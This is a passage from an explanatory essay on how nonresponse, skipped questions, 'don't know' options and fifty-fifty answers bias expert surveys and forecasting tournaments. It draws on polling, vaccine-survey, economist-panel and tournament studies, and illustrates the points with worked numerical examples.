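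In a small expert panel, the error from selection can be smaller than the error from chance. Even if chance alone decided who replied, the typical size of *ρ* would be 1 ÷ √(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number invited. That is about 0.1 for 100 people and 0.007 for 20,000, so a *ρ* of 0.05 is half of what chance would produce in the smaller group and seven times what it would produce in the larger one. If an institute gets 15 replies from 100 fusion experts and *σ* is 20, chance alone would typically put the average off by nearly five points. A *ρ* of 0.05 would put it off by 2.4 points, which the wide margin of error that the institute ought to publish would cover.

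The "effective sample size" often quoted in survey reports allows for the extra noise that comes from counting some respondents more than others. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this figure omits *ρ*, so a survey can have a traditional effective sample size of 2,000 and a bias-aware one of 71.

### Surveys that somebody could check

Measuring *ρ* requires knowing the true result from an outside source, such as an election count. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. Meng guessed that the many polls before that election had together reached perhaps 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. At that *ρ*, their combined answers were about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400 people.

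Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis on the 2024 round of the same survey, which had 60,000 respondents, and found that the pattern persisted. After allowing for turnout, *ρ* for Trump voters was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were only as informative as a random sample of 19, and the 88 in Wyoming were as informative as a random sample of 17. Chooi used unweighted answers because the survey's final weights use the election result, which pollsters don't have beforehand, so these figures describe the raw sample and not a finished forecast.

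Vaccination records allowed a similar check in 2021. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys with the official count of American adults who had had a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Facebook invited its own users to one survey, and about 250,000 a week replied. The Census Bureau ran another by text and email and got about 75,000 replies per round. The polling firm Ipsos ran the third for the news site Axios. It got only about 1,000 replies per round, but Ipsos had recruited its panel from postal addresses and given tablets to members without internet access.

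By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of US adults with at least one COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's survey overestimated it by 14. The much smaller Axios–Ipsos poll was off by about four points, and its 95% interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 responses gave an estimate about as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people would have given.

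The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points off in late May. Both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. They ranked the states by uptake poorly in March, though much better by May. Two of the three other small and medium-sized polls that Bradley and colleagues looked at also missed the official figure.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of this criticism, objects to reading too much into *ρ*. When analysts calculate *ρ* from a known true value, the result combines the effects of who replied and whether they answered correctly. If everyone in a perfect random sample gave the same wrong answer, the estimated *ρ* would be large although selection had played no part. A rising *ρ* also needn't mean that the sample is getting worse, because the population is changing too. Bradley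 and colleagues accept that their measure covers wrong answers as well as selection, and treat it as a general index of data quality. The 17-point error is no smaller as a result, but the effective sample sizes can't show an organiser how much better recruitment alone would have helped. Expert surveys have the same ambiguity, because an engineer who thinks 3% but types 10% to be polite adds to the error, as a missing sceptic does.

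### When the result is a share

Headlines about expert surveys often report a share, such as "40% of respondents are worried". Out of every 100 respondents, 40 are then worried and 60 aren't. If worried people reply 1.5 times as often as the rest, dividing the 40 by 1.5 corrects for this selective nonresponse and gives 26.7. The true share is 26.7 ÷ (26.7 + 60), or about 31%.

| How often worried people reply, compared with the rest | True share worried, if 40% of respondents are |
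|---|---|
| Half as often | 57% |
| Two-thirds as often | 50% |
| Equally often | 40% |
| 1.5 times as often | 31% |
| Twice as often | 25% |
| Three times as often | 18% |

The correction depends on the ratio of worried people's response rate to everyone else's, not on the overall response rate. Surveys with 60% and 6% response need the same correction if that ratio is the same, although a high response rate limits how extreme the ratio can be. For example, if 60% of those invited respond and worried people are 18% of those invited, they can't reply three times as often as the rest, because more than 100% of them would have to answer.

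A ratio of 1.5 would not undermine the claim that "a substantial minority of these experts are worried", but it would invalidate a comparison with another profession where 35% are worried. In Meng's terms, the same ratio at a 15% response rate means a *ρ* of about 0.08 and an effective sample size of 25.

### The worst case

Someone who refuses to assume any ratio can still say something. The share of all invited experts who are worried is

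(share of respondents worried × response rate) + (share of nonrespondents worried × nonresponse rate)

The only unknown is the share of nonrespondents who are worried, which must lie between 0% and 100%. With 40% of respondents worried and a 15% response rate, the true share across both groups is at least 0.40 × 15% = 6% and at most 6% + 85% = 91%. Economists call these limits worst-case bounds.

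The range is always as wide as the share of people missing, here 85 points, and a larger survey with the same response rate doesn't narrow it. Even good surveys can have a wide range. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, a report on the 1980 General Social Survey, works through the 25% nonresponse that was then typical of face-to-face surveys in the United States. At that rate, if the estimate from respondents is 50%, the true figure could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%.

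Statisticians have long known about worst-case bounds but mostly not used them. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran applied them to surveys with missing data in 1953 and gave them up because the results were often so conservative. The economist Charles Manski revived them. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he argues that researchers make stronger assumptions than they can defend because journals and the public reward definite answers. He would rather they publish a range that everyone can accept, and he thinks scientists should be frank about what they don't know if they want people to trust their findings.

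Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, show how much nonresponse can widen a real poll's margin of error. In the summer of 2024, the *New York Times* and Siena College called more than 113,000 registered voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who chose between Trump and Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of ±2.5 points. If the pollster knows nothing about the people who didn't respond, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 50.1%, with a margin of ±49.3 points.

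Dominitz and Manski then add assumptions one at a time. If between 30% and 70% of the nonrespondents favour Trump, which seems a safe assumption in a country split fairly evenly between two parties, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If support for Trump is between 0 and 10 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, the estimate is 49.5% and the margin 5.1 points. The comparable margin would be 1.3 points if nonresponse were random, which is the assumption behind the conventional formula.

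Limiting how far nonrespondents can differ from respondents gives a more useful range than 6% to 91%. The ends of that wider range require that either no nonrespondents are worried or all of them are, and hardly anyone believes either. If the organisers are willing to say that the share of nonrespondents who are worried is within 10 points of the share of respondents, the 40% becomes a range from 31.5% to 48.5%. A critic who finds 10 points too generous or too strict can substitute another number, and debating that number is better than debating whether a 15% response rate is "good enough".

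The midpoint is harder to defend as a best guess. If 15% of those invited responded and 2% of respondents held some unusual view, the midpoint would be about 43%. That estimate minimises the largest possible error, but it amounts to assuming that half of the nonrespondents hold the view. A starting point near 50% is reasonable for the two-candidate elections Dominitz and Manski had in mind, but not for rare opinions.

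Worst-case bounds on an average exist only if the possible answers have a minimum and a maximum. Probabilities run from 0% to 100%, so if respondents give an average of 10% at a 15% response rate, the average for everyone invited lies between 1.5% and 86.5%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, sets out the bounds for such outcomes, but a date such as "the year a fusion plant first sells power" has no maximum. Even one missing answer could therefore make the average arbitrarily late, and a missing answer of "never" would leave it undefined.

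### Why medians don't solve the problem

A few extreme answers can distort an average, which is one reason organisers who ask for dates often report the median. The median limits their effect, since someone who writes the year 10,000 counts for no more than someone who writes 2090, but it does not correct for a group of people whose forecasts are missing.

Suppose that of 100 experts, 60 would forecast 2% and 40 would forecast 20%. The median of all 100 forecasts is 2% and the mean is 9.2%. If 10% of the lower group and 20% of the higher group reply, there will be six replies of 2% and eight of 20%. The mean of those replies is 12.3% and the median is 20%.

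Forecasts seldom fall into two separate groups, and a median will usually move less than that, but the underlying shift is the same. If experts above the reported median replied 1.5 times as often as those below it, the reported figure is the 60th percentile of everyone invited. If they replied twice as often, it is the 67th. The 50th and 67th percentiles may be almost the same number where forecasts bunch together, but they may be far apart on questions about rare catastrophes or distant dates, where experts can differ by a factor of ten or more. Meng's identity gives the same result, because it holds for the share of people whose forecast falls below any chosen value, and the median is the value at which that share reaches one half.

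In the worst case, missing forecasts leave the median more uncertain than the mean. *Nonparametric Modeling of the Anchoring Effect in an Unfolding Bracket Design* (Vazquez-Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest, 1999) sets out Manski's bounds for a whole distribution, and these bounds imply that a low response rate leaves the median completely open. If only 15% of the invited experts respond, then for any value, such as 30%, the respondents below it make up at most 15% of those invited, and the missing 85% could all be below it or all above it. The share below that value could therefore be more than half or less than half, so the median of all the invited experts could be any probability.

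Responses put limits on the median forecast of everyone invited only if more than half of them respond, and those limits tighten slowly as the response rate rises. At 55% response, the median lies between the 9th and 91st percentiles of the respondents' forecasts. At 75%, it lies between the 33rd and 67th.

### A mean that looks right and a spread that is too narrow

Selective nonresponse can also mislead without changing the average. Suppose that of 1,000 experts, 250 would say 5%, 500 would say 25%, and 250 would say 45%. Experts who would say 25% reply 30% of the time, while the others reply 10% of the time, perhaps because they expect colleagues to think them foolish or alarmist. That yields 25, 150 and 25 replies. The mean is 25% both for all the experts and for those who reply, but the 5% and 45% forecasts make up only a quarter of the replies, though half of the experts hold those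 views.

Half of the invited experts hold the middle view, compared with three-quarters of the respondents. The standard deviation is therefore 10 points among respondents instead of 14, and readers will think the profession largely agrees. Organisers often treat the spread of experts' answers as a sign of how uncertain a matter is, so they would report too little uncertainty even though the average happens to be correct.

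Nonresponse can also make a profession look more divided than it is. If the forecasters with the highest and lowest estimates reply 30% of the time and those in the middle reply 10% of the time, the mean is still 25% but the standard deviation is 17 points.

The average would not reveal either problem, because the correlation between replying and the forecast is zero in both cases. The spread is distorted by a correlation between replying and the forecast's distance from the mean, so a survey can pass a check on its mean and still misstate the spread. Meng argues more generally that data quality depends on the purpose, and that a dataset can be excellent for estimating one quantity and useless for another.

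*Partial identification of spread parameters* (Stoye, 2010) gives worst-case bounds for measures of spread, including the variance and the interquartile range, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. At a 15% response rate, the interquartile range of probability forecasts could be anywhere from zero, if the missing 85% all hold the same view, to 100 points, if half of them would say 0% and the other half 100%.

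### What a response rate is worth

Response rates are only weakly linked to nonresponse bias, although survey researchers long judged surveys by them. In 2006 the survey methodologist Robert Groves pooled 30 studies that had some means of measuring this bias, such as official records covering both respondents and nonrespondents. Across 235 estimates, the nonresponse rate explained only about 11% of the variation in bias. Two years later, Groves and Emilia Peytcheva found that the rate was again a poor guide across 959 estimates from 59 studies. Much of the variation was between questions in the same survey, which all had much the same response rate.

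J. Michael Brick and Roger Tourangeau later reanalysed the 2008 data and found a stronger relationship between response rates and bias when they averaged the bias over all the estimates in each survey and compared whole surveys. Both results can hold because the covariance in the formula differs from question to question, so a response rate can't predict the bias in any one answer very well. Surveys with low response rates can still do worse overall, since the average propensity in the denominator applies to the whole survey.

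Low response rates bias some survey questions much more than others. The Pew Research Center found that telephone polls with low response rates overstate the share of American adults who took part in a sports or recreation group in the past year by about 16 points. These polls also have substantial bias on volunteering, but they do well on party allegiance and religious affiliation. A likely reason is that people who join clubs and volunteer are also more willing to answer a stranger's questions. Organisers of expert surveys should therefore worry most about questions on which a person's view gives them a reason to take part.

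None of the pooled studies shows how much missing forecasts distort an average of expert opinion. The studies mostly cover households and facts that can be checked against records, and no records exist of experts' private forecasts, such as what fusion scientists expect for 2045.

Getting more replies doesn't always reduce the error either. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found no proof that efforts to raise response rates automatically reduce bias, and warned that extraordinary efforts to win over reluctant people may increase it for some estimates. Among the fusion experts, the average was 3.3 points too high when 30% of the optimists and 15% of the sceptics replied. If the institute sends three reminders that raise those rates to 60% and 20%, the overall response rate rises from 22.5% to 40%, but the error grows to 5 points.

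## Skipped questions, "don't know" and fifty per cent

A participant's skipped question is easier to interpret than an ignored email, because the organisers have the person's other answers. Suppose a fusion engineer forecasts on 19 of 20 questions and skips the one about selling power to a grid by 2045. She was willing to give numbers elsewhere, so she probably skipped it because of something about that question. If she had answered only the first 12 questions, she would more likely have run out of time, and her blanks would reveal little about her views on the rest.

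Badly designed forms also cause blanks. An answer box that accepts only whole numbers will reject "10–40" and "under 1%", and an expert who gets an error message may move on without answering. The organisers cannot then distinguish her blank from that of a colleague who scrolled past the question, unless the software records what each person saw and typed.

Organisers can also easily test how the form of a question affects abstention by giving one form to a random half of participants and another to the rest, then comparing how many abstain from each.

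### Offering a "no opinion" option

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many experiments of this kind on American survey respondents and collected them in a 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. In one, the 1974 General Social Survey asked respondents for their opinion of how the courts treated criminals, but offered "don't know" as an answer to only a random half of them. The other half could still say that they didn't know. The survey's staff repeated the experiment in 1982, and *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that the effect generally held up.

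In Schuman and Presser's experiments, offering an explicit "don't know" option typically drew around a fifth of the sample away from the other answers. Many people who would otherwise state an opinion will thus decline to do so when given that option. Survey researchers disagree about whether the extra opinions collected without it are worth having. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) concludes from Schuman and Presser that anyone who wants informed opinion should offer "don't know".

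If the option removes a fifth of the answers, the margin of error widens by about 12%, whatever the size of the survey, so the remaining answers have to be better to make up for it.

In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues used nine experiments from three household surveys to test whether offering a "don't know" option improves the quality of answers. If the option removes made-up opinions, the remaining answers should be more consistent when people are asked again later, and should respond more sensibly to changes in details that ought to matter. The experiments showed neither improvement. People with the least schooling chose the option most often. It was also more popular late in the interview and among people who answered in private, as one would expect if people used it to avoid the effort of answering.

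Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, say this became the conventional wisdom and think it is time to reassess it. They accept that some people use "don't know" to save effort. But the interviews behind the finding took place around 1990, face to face or by telephone. Experts today usually fill in a web form alone, which may make both skipping and careless answering easier.

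These tests also transfer poorly to forecasting. An opinion about the courts has no right answer, so Krosnick and colleagues judged quality partly by consistency, but an expert who says 5% every time can be consistent and wrong. Organisers of a forecasting survey can measure accuracy directly by offering "don't know" to a random half of their experts and comparing the two halves' Brier scores once the outcomes are known. Bennett and colleagues used trivia questions, which do have right answers, and found that letting people choose their questions helped in some versions of the experiment, but the benefit disappeared in a repeat.

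### "Fifty-fifty"

Some people answer 50% when they have no idea, instead of skipping the question. In the 1990s, several surveys asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and got a suspicious number of answers at exactly 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which many people use to mean that they have no idea. In their two studies, the excess disappeared when they replaced the open question with a scale that showed the possible answers. People answering an open question can turn the phrase straight into a number, and seeing a scale probably prompts them to notice that 50 is far from 1.

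Someone who writes 50% in this sense has abstained, but the organisers will count the answer as a forecast. Take 40 experts who estimate the chance of a rare accident. Thirty of them give real forecasts that average 4%, and ten write 50% because they have no idea. The reported average is

(30 × 4% + 10 × 50%) ÷ 40 = 15.5%

This is almost four times what the experts with a view believe. If the ten had left the box blank, the average would have stayed at 4%. In general, the average moves by the share of empty fifties multiplied by the distance between 50% and the real average, so the damage depends on what the question is about:

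| Average of the 30 real forecasts | Average after ten people add 50% | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3% | +12.3 |
| 4% | 15.5% | +11.5 |
| 20% | 27.5% | +7.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 80% | −10 |

The ten answers do no harm to the average when the event really is about as likely as not. They mislead most about rare disasters and near-certainties. The median moves less than the average, but the ten extra fifties still push it from between the 15th and 16th lowest of the 30 real forecasts to between the 20th and 21st. A journalist could also accurately report that a quarter of the experts gave the accident at least even odds, although none of those ten meant that.

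Deleting every 50% answer is too crude. Suppose four of the ten really believed the chance was even. The average of the 34 real forecasts would then be 9.4%, so 15.5% would be too high and 4% too low. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) looks for a statistical correction that redistributes the excess 50% answers over other probabilities. Any such method has to assume something about what those people would otherwise have said.

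Organisers can avoid the assumption by asking people what their numbers mean. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether each number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. The researchers suspected that 50% would mean "don't know" more often than other numbers did, especially among people with little education or little skill with numbers.

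If education makes people less likely to write 50% when they mean "don't know", fusion scientists and economists should do so less than the public does. But experts who know they will be scored may write 50% for a different reason. An engineer who believes a probability lies between 10% and 40% minimises her worst expected Brier score by writing 40%, and someone with no idea at all does so by writing 50%. Scoring gives neither of them a reason to reveal that they would rather have abstained.

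### Letting people answer with a range

A form can also let people say how vague their belief is. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, did this in a 2016 module of the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. Respondents gave the percentage chances that they would develop dementia late in life, buy long-term care insurance and enter a nursing home. After each answer, they were asked whether the number was exact or whether they had rounded or approximated. Those who had rounded or approximated could then give an exact figure or a range.

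Nearly half of the respondents held a range for their chance of dementia, and the shares were similar for insurance and nursing homes. Ordinary people therefore often have no single number in mind when asked about their own lives. A standard survey would have recorded one number from each respondent without showing who held a range.

Giustinelli et al. (2022) also compared people's first answers with the ones they gave after the follow-up, and found that the first answers tended to be too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. Rounded answers can therefore pull an average towards the middle, as "fifty-fifty" answers do, but they are harder to spot because an answer of 10% from someone who means 4% doesn't stand out.

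Far fewer respondents gave ranges for long-term care when they were asked to imagine that they knew whether they would have dementia, so much of their vagueness evidently came from not knowing this. Organisers of expert surveys can also ask conditional questions. An engineer who can't put a single number on commercial fusion by 2045 may be able to give one assuming that a test reactor runs continuously for a month before 2035, and another assuming that none does.

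Ranges also give the organisers something better than 50% to put in the average. If the ten undecided experts in the accident example had answered "0% to 100%", the average of all 40 would lie between 3% and 28%, the same worst-case bounds as if the ten had left the question blank. If they had answered "1% to 20%", it would lie between 3.3% and 8%. Experts who can't settle on one number can therefore still narrow the bounds considerably, but only if the form accepts ranges.

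### The Chicago economists' panel

Organisers of expert surveys rarely publish who declined which question. The University of Chicago's business school is an exception. It has polled a panel of leading academic economists since September 2011, first through its Initiative on Global Markets (IGM) and now through the Kent Clark Center. Members receive a statement about the economy and choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle. They can also choose "no opinion" or not answer. They rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and the organisers publish each person's response by name. Most statements are about policy, but some are forecasts.

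Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, studied the responses to 80 statements from roughly the panel's first year. "Uncertain" and "no opinion" varied with the same characteristics of people and questions, so Gordon and Dahl combined them. Together they made up about a quarter of all answers. Their share was 25 percentage points lower on subjects with a large economics literature than on subjects with none. Among answers to the same statement, members were also somewhat less likely to be uncertain if it was in their own field.

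"Did not answer", by contrast, was related to the economist's gender and age but not to any feature of the statement that Gordon and Dahl had recorded, so they inferred that the silent members were busy rather than unsure. If they were right, an empty row in the panel's results is much less informative than a "no opinion". The inference is reasonable but not certain, since features such as the size of the literature wouldn't show whether a member stayed silent because the subject was awkward for her personally.

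One of the forecasts shows how much the treatment of uncertain answers can change a summary of the results. The panel judged the statement that the Federal Reserve's new policies of 2011 would raise economic growth in 2012 by at least one percentage point. Of the economists, 41% were uncertain, 37% disagreed, 17% strongly disagreed and nobody agreed. A reporter could accurately write that just over half of them rejected the claim, or that every economist who took a side rejected it, but the second version leaves out "uncertain", the most common answer.

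Researchers don't agree on what counts as abstaining either. Sievertsen and Smith (2022), in *Male and female voices in economics*, used the Chicago panel together with its younger European counterpart, which gave them 104 economists and 396 statements. They grouped the answers differently:

| What the economist did | Gordon and Dahl's category | Sievertsen and Smith's category |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked "uncertain" | Unsure | Gave an opinion |
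| Ticked "no opinion" | Unsure | Gave no opinion |
| Did not answer | Kept apart, as probably busy | Gave no opinion |

Sievertsen and Smith found that about 82 of every 100 requests produced an opinion, but about 18 of those 82 opinions were "uncertain", so only about 64 requests led an economist to take a side. The share of economists giving an opinion ranged from 53% on one statement to 100% on others.

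### Ignorance or reluctance to guess

The natural reading of "don't know" is that the person knows less than those who answered, and the effect of the literature on the Chicago panel supports it. But the person may know just as much and need to be surer before answering, as Beatty and Herrmann's account allows.

Comparing men and women is one way to look for this, because those on the panel have similar positions and training. Gordon and Dahl found that men were 8 percentage points less likely than women to be uncertain. The gap hardly changed when they allowed for the subject of the statement, and was still 7 points when they also allowed for each economist's general confidence.

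Sarsons and Xu (2021) found in *Confidence Men?* that women on the panel gave judgments less often than men, gave fewer "strong" answers and were less confident in their accuracy. They attribute the confidence gap to questions outside an economist's own field. Men were 5 points less likely to answer "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" outside their field than inside it, and women were 9.2 points less likely (paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The gender confidence gap in economics*, 2021). The result held when Sarsons and Xu allowed for how many subjects each economist had published on, so a narrower range of expertise among the women doesn't seem to explain it. In an earlier account of the research, Sarsons and Xu (2015) give the example of a man and a woman who both study labour markets. They are equally confident about labour questions, but her confidence falls further than his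 when the subject is the banking crisis.

Sievertsen and Smith reach a different conclusion about the role of expertise. In their larger set of answers, men were 9.4 points more likely to give an opinion, and the gap existed both inside and outside economists' own fields. The differences in confidence and in strong opinions were largest between male and female experts on questions of core theory. The published version, *The gender gap in expert voices* (2025), keeps the conclusion that men were more likely to give an opinion in every field of economics.

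Part of the 9.4-point gap may have nothing to do with caution, since Sievertsen and Smith count members who didn't answer, and those members may have been busy. Being busy can't explain why women who did answer were 4.5 points more likely than men to tick "uncertain". However, the two panels together include only 22 women. Sievertsen and Smith's margins of error allow for correlation between answers to the same statement, but not between answers by the same person. A few very cautious women who each answered hundreds of statements could therefore make the gap look more firmly established than it is. With so few women, it is unsurprising that two analyses differ over where the gap appears.

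Sarsons and Xu say their data can't determine which economists have the right amount of confidence, because most of the panel's statements have no agreed answer to check against. Exam questions do have agreed answers. Katherine Baldiga's experiment, published in 2014 as *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, used practice questions from the SAT subject tests that American students took for university admission. When there was no penalty for wrong answers, everybody answered every question. When there was a small penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew the material just as well and were just as confident. Differences in attitudes to risk accounted for less than half of the gap.

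People who skipped also lost by it. The SAT subject tests gave one point for a right answer and took away a quarter of a point for a wrong one on questions with five options. A blind guess therefore gains nothing on average:

1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0

But a student who can rule out even one option gains 1/16 of a point on average by guessing, and one who has narrowed the choice to two options gains 3/8. Someone who leaves such a question blank gets no credit for partial knowledge. Baldiga found that, among people with the same knowledge of the material, those who skipped questions did significantly worse on the test.

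This is the clearest evidence that a blank partly measures willingness to guess. But the participants were taking a test and hadn't spent decades on the subject, and an economist who publishes an answer under her own name faces an unwritten penalty. Women may not hold back in every setting, either. *Men are from Mars and Women Too*, a meta-analysis of overconfidence experiments, couldn't rule out that the difference in self-confidence between men and women was zero. Baldiga's result is compatible with this, since the women in that experiment skipped more questions without being less confident. The meta-analysis also found that one experiment's result is a poor guide to the others, so a gap on the Chicago panel is weak evidence of one among fusion engineers.

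Willingness to guess seems to affect how sure a panel looks more than which side it takes. Sievertsen and Smith reweighted the economists' answers as if 80% of the panel were women, roughly the reverse of its actual make-up. "Uncertain" became the most common answer on 75 of the 396 statements, up from 47, but the most common answer switched between agreement and disagreement on only three. They also object to the panel publishing results weighted by members' confidence, which reduces the influence of cautious people. The effect by gender is small, as women supplied 19% of the opinions and 18% after weighting, but any member who is modest by temperament also loses influence.

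Political commitment can also make people more willing to answer. Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident?*, found that certainty on the Chicago panel mostly tracked how much economists agreed, as it should. But members who consistently favoured free markets or state intervention were more certain than their colleagues on topics close to that divide. On those topics, dropping the uncertain answers would leave a more ideological group than the organisers invited.

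Removing the option to abstain wouldn't remove the caution. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates by majority vote, and its members can't vote "uncertain". Sievertsen and Smith found that, in votes from 260 of its meetings between 1997 and 2020, women were 11.6 points more likely than men to vote to keep the rate unchanged. Some votes for no change surely reflected a judgment that the rate was right. But a member who is unsure can also vote for no change, just as a survey respondent can write 50%, and the published record doesn't distinguish the two kinds of vote.

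## Tournaments: the questions people skip and the people who drop out

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for a long list of questions, and the organizers rank them by accuracy once the outcomes are known. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a large tournament in 2011. Tetlock and his fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast international events.

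Unlike the organisers of the Chicago panel, tournament organisers eventually learn the answers to most of their questions, so they can check whether the people who skip questions are worse forecasters. But entrants choose their own questions, and many lose interest. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) describes the Good Judgment Project's data as very sparse because so many pairs of person and question had no forecast.

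### Ranking people who answered different questions

Suppose Anna forecasts ten easy questions and gets an average Brier score of 0.05. Ben also gets 0.05 on those ten, then takes on ten hard questions and gets 0.30 on them. His average is

(10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.30) ÷ 20 = 0.175

The leaderboard therefore puts Anna well ahead of Ben, even though he matched her on every question she answered. If there is a prize, Ben will learn to skip hard questions, and the organisers will lose forecasts where they probably need them most.

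With hundreds of entrants, a tournament may have no questions that everyone answered, so organisers need another way to compare people. When a forecaster skipped a question, the Good Judgment Project gave them the median score of the others in their experimental group. It also paid volunteers only if they forecast at least 25 questions in a season.

If the median score was 0.06 on the easy questions and 0.35 on the hard ones, Anna now gets 0.35 for each of the ten she skipped, and her average rises to 0.20. Ben's stays at 0.175, so he moves ahead. Organisers can also subtract the median score on each question from each person's own score, so that a negative result means better than the typical entrant:

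| Method | Anna | Ben | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.05 | 0.175 | Anna |
| Median score for skipped questions | 0.20 | 0.175 | Ben |
| Score minus the median, averaged over questions answered | −0.01 | −0.03 | Ben |

These two fixes are almost the same, since giving someone the median score for a skipped question amounts to giving them a relative score of zero. They differ only in whether the average covers every question or just the ones the person answered. Averaging over answered questions lets someone win by making a single brilliant forecast and stopping, while averaging over all questions prevents a good forecaster who has time for only a few from winning.

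Filling in the median also gives weak forecasters a reason to skip. If Chloe expects to score 0.45 on the hard questions, she does better by leaving them blank and taking 0.35. Someone who is worse than the median on everything would do best to skip everything and finish in the middle of the table, which is presumably one reason to require a minimum number of forecasts. Organisers can make skipping less attractive by filling in the mean instead, because a few very bad forecasts pull the mean up. If five people score 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.81, the median is 0.16 and the mean is 0.27.

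A relative score also depends on who else answered the same questions. If only the twenty strongest entrants attempt the hard questions, the median there might be 0.20 instead of 0.35. Ben's 0.30 would then hurt his relative score, even though his forecasts were no worse than before.

### Comparing forecasters two at a time

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub faced this problem when it collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research teams, which joined at different times and didn't all cover every week or state. It scored their ranges with a measure that penalises both width and misses, so lower scores are better. These scores grow with the size of the epidemic, so a team that forecast only in a quiet summer would get a far better average than one that also forecast the winter surge.

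The Hub's researchers therefore compared the teams in pairs. For each pair, they took only the forecasts that both teams had made and divided one team's average score by the other's. They then combined each team's ratios into a geometric mean (multiply them together and take the root) and divided the result by the same figure for a simple baseline model. Here is an invented case with equal numbers of summer and winter weeks:

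| | Summer average | Winter average | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Team X | 16 | 80 | 48 |
| Team Y | 18 | no forecasts | 18 |

On the plain average, Y looks far better than X. Over the summer, which both forecast, X's score is 0.89 times Y's (16 ÷ 18). X's score is 0.8 times the baseline's (48 ÷ 60), and Y's is 0.9 times the baseline's (18 ÷ 20). Combining these ratios gives final figures of 0.8 for X and 0.9 for Y, so X is 20% better than the baseline and Y is 10% better.

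Pairwise comparison corrects for questions that are hard for everyone, but not for a team that skips the weeks when its own model is doing badly. If Y looks at its model's output each Monday and submits only when the numbers seem sensible, every comparison with Y uses weeks that Y picked. Other teams' scores show how hard a skipped week was, but nobody has a record of what Y would have submitted. In statistical terms, the method requires forecasts to be missing at random, and Y's are missing not at random.

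Whether that matters depends on what the ranking is for. A health department that can use another model whenever Y has no forecast may only care how good Y's forecasts are, but one that has to rely on a single team all year also needs to know about the weeks when that team doesn't submit one.

### What the choice of questions reveals

These repairs treat skipped questions as a nuisance, but skipping may also indicate who forecasts well. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found that good forecasters tend to select more questions than bad ones.

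Merkle and colleagues extended a psychometric model that researchers had recently developed for probability forecasts. Testing companies use models of this kind to score exams in which candidates get different questions. The models typically estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that doing well on a hard question counts for more. The extended model also used the record of which questions each person had chosen, and Merkle and colleagues concluded that this record adds useful information beyond the forecasts themselves.

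An invented example shows why the choices could help. Suppose half the entrants are good forecasters, who answer any given question 60% of the time, and half are weak ones, who answer 40% of the time. A newcomer answers 12 of the first 20 questions, none of which has resolved yet. The odds that she is one of the good ones are

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)¹² × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)⁸ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5 to 1

The organisers can thus be about 83% sure that she is good before they have scored any forecasts. But real people answer in bursts and skip whole subjects, so twenty of their choices carry less information than twenty coin tosses would.

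Several things could explain the link between answering more questions and forecasting well. Good forecasters may know more, and so find more questions they can tackle. People may also improve with the practice of answering many questions. Poor scores may discourage people from answering later questions, in which case their choices partly reflect results that the organisers already have. A count of questions answered also mixes skipping with dropout, because someone who quits in November has answered fewer than someone who stays until June.

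Merkle and colleagues suggest that a model like theirs could give people an incentive to take part. I expect it would, but it could also make participation a less reliable sign of ability. Once entrants know that answering more questions raises their estimated ability, weak forecasters have a reason to answer everything.

### When abstention improves the aggregate

Merkle and colleagues' finding concerns differences between people, so it doesn't show that individuals skip the questions they would have got wrong. Bennett and colleagues came closer to testing that in their trivia experiments, because they randomly assigned who could choose their questions, but their results were mixed.

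Those experiments favored choice in one respect. Everyone answered 25 questions whether or not they chose them, so choosing changed which questions people answered but not how many. In a tournament, skipping a question usually means one fewer forecast, and averages get more accurate as forecasts are added because individual errors partly cancel out.

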